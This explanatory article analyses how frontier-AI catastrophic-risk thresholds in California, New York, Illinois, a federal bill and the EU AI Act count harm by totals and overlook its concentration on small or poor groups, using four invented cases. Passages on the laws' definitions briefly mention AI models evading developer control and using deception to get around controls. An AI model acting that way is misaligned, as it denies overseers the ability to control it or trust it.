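# How catastrophic-risk thresholds for frontier AI treat the distribution of harm

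## What is a catastrophic-risk threshold, and how can it hide a judgement about who is harmed?

A catastrophic-risk threshold is the level of possible harm from an AI model above which ordinary precautions are considered inadequate and the developer takes on special duties, such as extra testing, tighter security or a halt to release. It may be set in a law or in an AI company's own safety policy, often as a number of casualties or a sum of money. Such a number measures how much harm there is but not who suffers it, so the same total could be spread thinly across a whole country or fall almost entirely on one village.

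Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use a definition tied to the most advanced models of the moment, so a model leaves the frontier as better ones arrive. They are concerned that many of these models' abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that helps a scientist develop a medicine may also help a terrorist develop a toxin. They name cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons among the dangers, and treat the loss of human control over AI systems as a more speculative one.

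A company about to release a model has strong reasons to find the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance leaves less room for this motivated reasoning. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, add that a developer who has to sort its systems by expected harm must first look for the harms, and that the public can then see how much risk it is accepting. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR.

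### Four things called thresholds

People use the word for lines drawn in four different quantities: training computation, model capability, estimated risk, and the size of the harm itself.

Training computation, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is easy to measure and forecast. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. Bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute is a rough guide to capability, but it is a less reliable guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities while giving evaluators too many large, harmless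 models to assess. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, the experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and agreed less strongly that compute can identify models for closer scrutiny (0.68).

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards, for instance the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for it before release, and most company policies use such thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite a METR count that found them in nine of twelve policies. But the damage a capability causes also depends on how many malicious people can reach the model, how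 competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, do not show up in a model's performance at all.

Risk thresholds address harm more directly, by limiting the estimated likelihood and severity of a bad outcome. US aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds ideal in theory, but say estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set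 capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then models how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which governs the release.

All of this depends on a definition of severe harm. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes, then identifies the scenarios that could produce them, and then the capabilities that would enable each scenario. A definition's severity measure is the quantity in which it counts harm. California and New York law sets the line at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework refers to the death or injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't attach probabilities to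 specific risks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a scale on which "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. All of these figures are totals, though the highest casualty figure is 20,000 times the lowest.

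### What a total leaves out

Suppose an event harms some of the n people in a population, and write hᵢ for the harm to person i, in whatever unit the threshold uses. The total is

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

H is an aggregate measure. It is the sum of the harm to all victims, and does not show who they are or how the harm is divided among them. If the third person and the seventh each suffered the other's harm instead, h₃ and h₇ would swap values and H would not change, because the order of addition makes no difference. When the unit is deaths, every hᵢ is either 1 or 0 and H is the number of people killed. Two disasters that each kill 60 people have the same H, whoever the 60 are.

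H leaves out more information when harm is measured in money than in deaths, because a financial loss can be divided among people and a death cannot. A $1 billion loss can fall on one company or take $1,000 from each of a million families, and H is the same in both cases.

Bringing in probability does not bring the victims back. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one route of attack, labelled j, as

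E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of attempts in a year, Pⱼ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and hⱼ the expected harm from a success, in a single unit fixed beforehand for the domain. With 200 attempts, a 1 percent success rate and $5 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. To find what AI adds, they subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, and sum the differences over all the routes. The subscript here counts routes of attack, not people. Whoever supplies the figure for hⱼ has already added the victims together, and a capability threshold derived from the result inherits the omission even though it mentions no victims at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* contains the general version of this point. A choice of criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, Koessler and colleagues write, and that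 viewpoint is "rarely made explicit". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to the same thought from the technical side: evaluations that set capability thresholds can encode a tolerance for risk implicitly.

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the principle of utility, because they are based on outcomes and general welfare. They also think that designers can account for fairness or rights, and give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which must meet tighter limits where the people exposed are especially vulnerable, as in schools, hospitals and prisons. A plain count of deaths also involves a moral judgement, because it treats every life alike, a form of impartiality that many people would defend. But the number alone doesn't show whether the people who set it considered the alternatives.

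In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot which reinforces delusions poses a different risk to a user with psychosis than to other users, and that existing severity scales do not adjust for the affected population. They also acknowledge that the choice of thresholds has "distributional consequences". Deaths and property damage are easy to count, so they are more readily included in a threshold than diffuse harms or harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Their evidence is a walkthrough of ten incidents that relied on the assessors' judgement, so it supports a claim about how the scales work but not an estimate of how much harm they miss. Companies also favour large-scale harms earlier, when they decide which risks their frameworks should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*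 (2025) lists, among the features of a suitable risk, impacts that could be severe and "felt on a large scale".

A few months before California legislated, Caputo and colleagues wrote that setting acceptable risk levels was an important political question that governments were leaving to companies. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disliked letting companies set these levels more than any other proposal (−1.43). They preferred panels of many stakeholders (1.08) and wanted input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04), though somewhat less than from academics (1.43).

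### Three ways in which harm can be concentrated

To say that harm is concentrated may mean any of three things, and each depends on information that H throws away.

One group, G, may bear nearly all of the total harm, H. The fraction H_G/H is then close to 1, where H_G is the harm suffered by all members of G together. To see this, an assessor has to know which victims belong to G.

A small group may lose a large share of its members. The relevant fraction is then H_G/N_G, where H_G is the number of deaths in the group and N_G is its population. This fraction does not include deaths in the rest of the world.

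Or the victims may already have been badly off, for example because they were poor, ill, or without savings or insurance. The assessor then needs to know each person's situation before the event, because the same loss may do more damage to someone with little to fall back on.

Concentrated harm in the full sense falls mainly on one identifiable group and is large relative to that group's size or means. Harm can meet one of these conditions without the other. If an attack kills 60 nurses in a country that has three million of them, nurses bear all of the harm, but the profession loses only one member in 50,000. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people around the world, including 40 in an isolated community of 400, that community accounts for 0.04 percent of the deaths but loses a tenth of its people. Harm can also fall on people who were already badly off without wiping out a large part of any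 small group, as when a fraud takes a little from every poor household in a large country.

Researchers have begun to measure how unevenly recorded AI harms are distributed. *AI Harmonics* (2025) does this with Lorenz curves, which economists use to show income inequality. It plots how harm is divided among the stakeholder groups in a set of AI incidents, and ranks categories of harm by how concentrated they are. The curves can help show whether some groups bear most of the harm, but on their own they can't show whether those groups were small or already poor.

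### Four invented cases

The cases below are invented to separate the size of a harm from its distribution. In each, a single event causes the harm, a frontier model contributes materially to it, and there are no other deaths, serious injuries or losses, so whether the case meets a threshold depends only on the amount of harm. The last column uses the expert study's five-level scale, on which "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses, and "severe" is the next level up.

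| Case | Total harm | Who bears it | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion? | Level on the scale of Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 deaths | People spread over a country of 300 million | Crosses | Substantial |
| B | 40 deaths | A community of 400 | Does not cross | Substantial |
| C | $1.2 billion in property | Large firms | Crosses | Severe |
| D | $80 million | 100,000 poor households, $800 each | Does not cross | Substantial |

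Under the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, the scattered deaths (A) and the firms' losses (C) count as catastrophes, but the deaths in the small community (B) and the poor households' losses (D) do not. On the expert scale, none of the four is catastrophic, and the two sets of deaths are at the same level. Measuring deaths as a share of the population would rank B above A, because the community loses one person in ten, 500,000 times the rate in A, where the country loses one in five million.

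Cases A and B differ in total harm as well as in how it is spread, so anyone who cares only about the number of deaths will judge A to be worse. A cleaner test keeps each total fixed and changes where the harm falls. Case A would still cross the line if all 60 deaths occurred in one village, and case B would still fall short if its 40 deaths were scattered across the country. The results would also stay the same if poor households lost the $1.2 billion and a single bank lost the $80 million. A threshold is distribution-sensitive if this kind of change could alter its result, and the line of 50 people or $1 billion is not.

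In case B, the community of 400 would cross the threshold only at its 51st death, when about one in eight of its members had died. A community of 50 could lose everyone without crossing it. In case D, each household would have to lose more than $10,000, or more than 1.25 million households would have to lose $800 each.

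## What do US laws on frontier AI count as a catastrophe?

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on September 29, 2025. New York and Illinois have since copied its definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word, and a bill in Congress uses it with small changes. Under that definition, harm counts toward the threshold only if it comes from a single incident that happens in one of the ways the legislature listed.

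### The California definition, clause by clause

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The work may be developing, storing, using or deploying the model.

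The definition concerns a risk, so a company has to apply it before any harm occurs. The legislature put numbers on the severity of the harm but not on its likelihood, and it did not define "foreseeable" or "material". Two companies that each saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200 deaths could reasonably disagree about whether the law covers that risk.

Under the act, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Like other compute thresholds, this one can miss a small but dangerous model. Legislators recognized this, writing in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. The model need not be the only cause of the harm, since "materially contribute" can cover a model that helps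 a terrorist who also has a laboratory and accomplices.

The act appears to count deaths and serious injuries together. On that reading, 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would cross the threshold, and so would 51 serious injuries with no deaths. The act does not define a serious injury. It counts property damage separately, and the two counts cannot be combined. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither test, because each requires more than that amount.

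The text refers to "people", not "Californians" or "residents", and sets no limit on where the victims live. Deaths of 51 people in a poor village abroad would therefore count the same as 51 deaths in Los Angeles. This fits the law's design, because its duties fall on developers and concern what they must assess, publish and report.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside AI models, and risks from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military operations, regardless of who is killed. A fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property damage.

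### One incident, three pathways

Under the single-incident rule, harms from separate incidents do not add up. If a model gave expert help with three unrelated chemical attacks that killed 20 people each, the 60 deaths would not count as a catastrophe. SB 53 does not define "incident", which matters most for financial crime. A fraud that one model runs against a million households over six months might count as one incident or a million.

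Earlier bills and drafts allowed more harm to be counted together. Senator Scott Wiener's previous bill, as it stood in June 2024, added together the damage from "multiple related incidents" when it dealt with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July 2025 the draft of his SB 53 still covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the committee's analysis that month, *SB 53* (2025). By September, legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". A court could infer from the deletion that they did not want the harm from a long-running fraud to be counted as a whole.

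The rule's wording treats all victims alike, but a theft meets it more easily when the money is in one place. A single break-in could take more than $1 billion from a bank. To take as much from poor households like those in case D, a thief would have to reach more than a million of them, often through many separate thefts. But an attack on a payment system that they all use could reach them in one incident.

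The incident must also follow a listed pathway. SB 53 has three, and the model must do one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

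SB 53 does not count harm caused in any other way, however large. If hospitals followed a model's mistaken advice on doses and 500 patients died, the deaths would not be a catastrophe under the law, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like murder or escaped anyone's control.

The list also became narrower during drafting. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would include helping a human hacker. The final text covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company now seems to fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 people die when the power fails. SB 1047 was broader than either version because it included a final category for other grave harms "of comparable severity". That category would have given regulators some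 room to address unforeseen harms, although the harms would still have had to be on a similar scale.

### When one death is enough

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, some of which need only one victim. If someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), the incident qualifies if it results in death or any bodily injury, serious or not. The same applies when a developer loses control of a model. A model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls can qualify with no victims, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, for which the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds apply.

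For a small community, the cause of the harm decides whether the developer must report it. The developer would have to tell the state about the 40 deaths in case B if stolen weights or a loss of control led to them. It would not have to if a terrorist with an ordinary account used the model to make a weapon that killed the same 40 people, because 40 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe and no other category fits. Financial loss below $1 billion is never enough on its own to require a report. The July draft required reports of loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and of any theft of weights, whether or not it hurt anyone.

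Most of the law's preventive duties concern catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing it. They must summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. No frontier developer, large or small, may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which covers a frontier developer's other general-purpose models as well as its largest.

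A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Some duties depend on neither definition. For example, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

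SB 53 requires a company to explain how it handles catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but it does not forbid the company to release a model that poses such a risk. How the law divides duties still matters for small groups, because companies must look beforehand only for dangers big enough to count as catastrophic, and the low threshold of one death applies after someone has died.

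### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use California's definitions of both terms. The pending federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026.

| Text | Status | Harm that makes a catastrophe | Pathways | Harm that makes stolen weights or loss of control a critical safety incident |
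|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Any death or bodily injury |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; many duties start in 2028 | Same | Same | Same |
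| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, not enacted | Same | Adds cyber weapons; help with a weapon must be "not publicly available" instead of "expert-level" | None |

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but the victims may live anywhere. All four texts exclude losses in equity value.

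One law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, adds to New York's third pathway the condition that the model must evade control in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislature's amending bill applies those words only to deception, in its definition of a critical safety incident. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from another firm, Morrison Foerster, treats the New York and California definitions of catastrophic risk as the same.

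The FRONTIER Act differs more in how it would use the definition. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both. Independent organisations licensed by the government would apply this standard to the largest developers, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The standard compares total benefit with total risk, whether or not the people who benefit are also the people in danger, so a large convenience for millions of subscribers could in principle outweigh a grave risk to one town.

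One of the bill's aims is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Its prospects are uncertain. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Where the figures came from

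The June 2024 text of SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and referred to "mass casualties" without saying how many people that meant. A cyberattack, or a serious crime by a model acting on its own, qualified if it caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons qualified only if it involved mass casualties.

The threshold also had more force in that bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the passages of his veto message that the committee's analysts quote, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved in critical decisions. Neither objection concerns the amount of harm. Addressing the second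 would have meant taking account of where a system is used, which SB 53 does not do.

By July 2025, SB 53 had a specific casualty threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a financial threshold of $1 billion, twice that of SB 1047. The final text kept the financial threshold but lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

In its July discussion of the bill's scope, the committee justified a high threshold by saying that the law should capture "only the most dire situations". This explains why the threshold was not as low as 5, but not why it was 100. The analysts also cite a group of experts convened by Newsom, which had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. That advice helps explain the choice of pathways, but not whether the threshold should be more than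 50 victims or more than 100.

The change to 50 is harder to explain. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September, lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Halving the casualty figure, which made the law broader, is not on the list. The analysts' discussion of scope uses the new number without comment. Neither discussion includes an argument for 50, 100 or $1 billion, or mentions how the harm might be spread among the victims.

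New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly used more than 100 people and $1 billion. Both states then adopted California's threshold of 50 people. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then agreed to a compromise that adopted much of that law. The shared number is therefore weak evidence that the three legislatures each examined the question and reached the same answer.

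The figures may also stay unchanged for a long time. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to do this for the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 has no rule for adjusting the $1 billion for inflation. New York and Illinois provide more opportunity for revision, since they require regular reports that may recommend changes to any part of their acts.

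### From "rights in money" to property

In July 2025 the financial half of the definition covered damage to "rights in money or property". The final version covers damage to or loss of "tangible or intangible" property. The committee's September analysis uses the new wording in its summary of the bill but the old wording in its commentary. The analysts may have thought the two meant the same thing, or they may not have updated the commentary.

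The change probably makes little difference for stolen savings. Lawyers commonly treat a bank balance as intangible property, and it would be odd to list theft as a pathway but exclude stolen money. Adding "loss of" may even help cover stolen savings, because a thief can take money without damaging anything.

It is less certain whether the law covers claims to future payments. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack shuts down a benefits agency for three months, and a million households each miss $1,500, for a total of $1.5 billion. Under the July wording, someone could argue that the attack had damaged the households' rights in money. Under the final wording, they would have to show a loss of property, and the agency might reply that it still owes the payments and will make them later. By then, some of the households may have missed rent or gone into debt. A court could still decide that a legal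 right to a benefit is intangible property, so the final wording makes it less clear that these losses count but does not clearly exclude them.

Wages lost when an attack closes a workplace are a weaker case under either version, because workers have a right to pay for work already done but usually not for shifts that never took place. Medical bills and temporary housing costs are similarly difficult to count, because they are expenses that result from the harm and not obviously damage to the victim's property. Renters who live from one payment to the next could therefore suffer badly in an incident that caused little countable property damage.

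Excluding equity has the opposite effect. If an attack cuts a company's market value by $20 billion and destroys $300 million of its property, only the $300 million counts. Richer households own most shares, so the rule mainly excludes their losses, although it also excludes those of workers whose pensions hold the stock. The September analysis lists this exclusion among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

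## Does the European Union's rights-based definition catch harm to particular groups?

The EU's AI Act sets no casualty or monetary threshold for the harms that makers of frontier models must guard against. Its two main terms for those harms, "systemic risk" and "serious incident", both cover damage to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. A harm can therefore count partly because of who suffers it, which is impossible under the American threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. But harms that spread widely within the EU fit the definition of systemic risk more easily, and a voluntary code of practice has narrowed the list of risks that companies must always assess.

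### Three conditions for a systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's compute threshold is meant to identify these models. Their providers, usually the companies that developed them, must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". Systemic risk plays much the same role here as catastrophic risk does in California, because it determines which dangers a company must look for before any harm occurs.

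According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions as they stood in May 2026, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
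- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on the model.

The phrase "at scale" sets no minimum number of victims. It refers to the spread of a problem through products, so a problem can spread at scale and still harm only a small group. Suppose hundreds of clinics use software built on a model that misunderstands symptoms described in a language with 20,000 speakers. The fault has spread along the value chain even though it can harm few people.

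The condition is also easier to meet for a risk than for a single event. In case B, 40 people die in a community of 400. If a model helped someone make the poison that killed them, it could help someone else poison a city, so the risk is large even though this poisoning killed 40. The definition therefore protects small groups well against dangers they share with everyone else, but it less easily covers a danger specific to one small group.

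The reference to the Union market is a bigger obstacle. Under a literal reading, harm to fundamental rights must also lead to a significant impact on that market. A poor community of 400 accounts for almost nothing in a market of about 450 million people. A regulator could read the phrase broadly, perhaps by arguing that a model that violates rights damages trust in AI products across the EU. But the Act does not define "significant", so a company could also read it narrowly.

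These words also limit the definition geographically. California's law counts victims wherever they live, but under the EU definition, deaths in a village outside the EU count only if the same danger has a significant impact on the Union market. A model that helps people make biological weapons would usually qualify, because the weapons could kill people anywhere, but a model that gives dangerous advice only in a language of rural West Africa might not.

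On paper, whether harm meets the European Union's rights-based definition can depend on who bears it. Suppose a model that screens loan applications wrongly rejects 10,000 people. If the errors fall at random, the lender has a faulty product, but if all 10,000 people belong to one ethnic minority, the lender has probably also broken discrimination law. Only the second case clearly involves the right to equal treatment. Whether the victims are poor matters much less, because EU equality law mainly protects people on grounds such as sex, ethnicity and disability.

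### Serious incidents: cases B and D

The definition of a serious incident applies after something has gone wrong, and its thresholds are far lower. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law duties meant to protect fundamental rights;
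- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Union's definition does not list specific ways a model must cause harm, so a single death from a model's mistaken medical advice would meet it. California's definition of catastrophe leaves out such a death.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines that start when a company learns that its model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the final Code, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property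 or a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

In case B, the company would have to report after the first of the 40 deaths and identify "the victim or affected group", as far as it knew. A death total leaves out this information, which the AI Office could use to see that one community had lost a tenth of its members. But the duty to report deaths does not depend on how they are distributed. The company would also have to report 40 deaths scattered across a continent, or a single death. The rule catches concentrated harm because it catches almost every death, so the AI Office has to work out which reports matter most.

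Case D, in which 100,000 poor households lose $800 each, is less certain because the Act does not define serious harm to property. An official who adds up the losses gets $80 million, which sounds serious. An official who considers each household separately may think $800 is too little, or may ask how much losing $800 would hurt a family with no savings. Only the last approach would take the victims' wealth into account.

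The question could be easier to answer for some causes of loss. If thieves used a model to break into a payment company, the model's provider might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, regardless of how much each household lost. If the payment company had also neglected its duties under data protection law, it might have breached duties that protect a fundamental right. If the fraud relied only on persuasive messages, neither ground for reporting would apply, and the answer would depend on the meaning of "serious".

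Case D is a single event. If thieves took the same money through thousands of separate frauds, the Code would have a problem similar to that of California's single-incident rule. The Code lets a company cover several similar serious incidents in one report, but each incident must be serious on its own.

### How discrimination left the main list

Companies need more guidance on systemic risk than the Act's definition provides. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, and they changed their treatment of discrimination over nine months.

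| Version | Where discrimination appeared | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five "selected" systemic risks | Include it when identifying risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A separate, optional list | Consider it, but assess it further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities |
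| Final text, July 2025 | Among examples of possible risks | Draw on the examples, then decide whether the risk is systemic |

The first draft covered large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or whole societies. Discrimination against a small community could fit that description, although "large-scale" left some doubt. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission (2025) dates to 19 December 2024, kept the category but gave illegal discrimination against "large numbers of people" as an example. The second draft also excluded intentional misuse from the category, so it would not have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to screen out a minority.

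The third draft moved discrimination off the main list. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, quotes the drafters' explanation that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Those laws included the EU's data protection regulation and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

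The change also followed from a strict reading of the first condition for a systemic risk, which is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting called this the core of the definition in a statement published with the final text. Weak models can discriminate too, so on this reading discrimination does not obviously qualify.

Civil-society groups objected strongly. CDT argued that the drafters had added a second condition, since a model already had to be highly capable to come under these rules and each risk now had to result from that capability. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, opposed making fundamental-rights measures voluntary. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in the drafting, made a similar complaint.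 *Human rights are universal, not optional*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the Act's lead negotiators also wrote to Virkkunen, arguing that a model's wide adoption can be enough to create such risks, even if its advanced capabilities do not cause them.

The negotiators' letter is useful evidence of what legislators intended, but the Act still contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The definition mentions reach as one way a risk can affect the market, and it is hard to see how that could replace the separate condition about capabilities.

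CDT also answered that discrimination can get worse as models improve. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. This weakens the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with the frontier. It does not prove that the risk is *specific* to the frontier, since smaller models showed the prejudice too. But the same objection applies to manipulation and cyber offence, which stayed on the list. Ordinary models can write propaganda and help with simple cyberattacks, and the drafters included these risks because more capable models could make them much worse. If a large increase in danger is enough to include those risks, it is not clear why it could never be enough to include discrimination.

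The drafters' other reason, that different laws would deal with the problem, has some force, because whether a model discriminates unlawfully often depends on who uses it and for what decision. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft from a company that hosts open AI models, had warned that assessing risks only at the level of the model, without regard to context, could be the wrong way to handle some better-documented harms. CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. The risk-assessment duties in the Digital Services Act, for example, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on companies that build or use an application, which may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to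 car engines, since regulators set safety standards for engines instead of separately certifying every car that uses one.

The drafters defended the change, but it is less clear how far companies had pressed for it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) reports that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. This gave the drafters a reason to make the Code more acceptable to industry, but it does not show that the companies objected to the item on discrimination in particular.

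### What the final Code requires

Under the final Safety and Security chapter, every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify others, the company lists risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and the environment. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

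The company has to draw on that list of examples, so it must consider discrimination. But under the chapter, a risk must meet all three conditions in the Act's definition. A company could decide that its model's bias against a minority is serious but not specific to high-impact capabilities, since older models had the same bias. It would then exclude the risk before the more demanding stages, in which it develops scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides how much risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators would have no duty to test for the bias either.

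The wording of the specified risks also affects whether they cover harm to small groups. The Code describes harmful manipulation as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A campaign to frighten 400 members of a religious minority out of voting fits neither target well, although the same passage mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. The cyber offence item covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. The item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers has no such limit, so the risk behind case B would be covered if the 40 people died in a chemical attack.

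The Code lists "asymmetric impact", which means that a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage, among the features that can help to make a risk systemic. The asymmetry is between the number of causes and the size of the effect, so the feature doesn't address harm concentrated on a few people. It covers a terrorist who kills thousands, but not a case where thousands of careless users ruin the lives of a few families.

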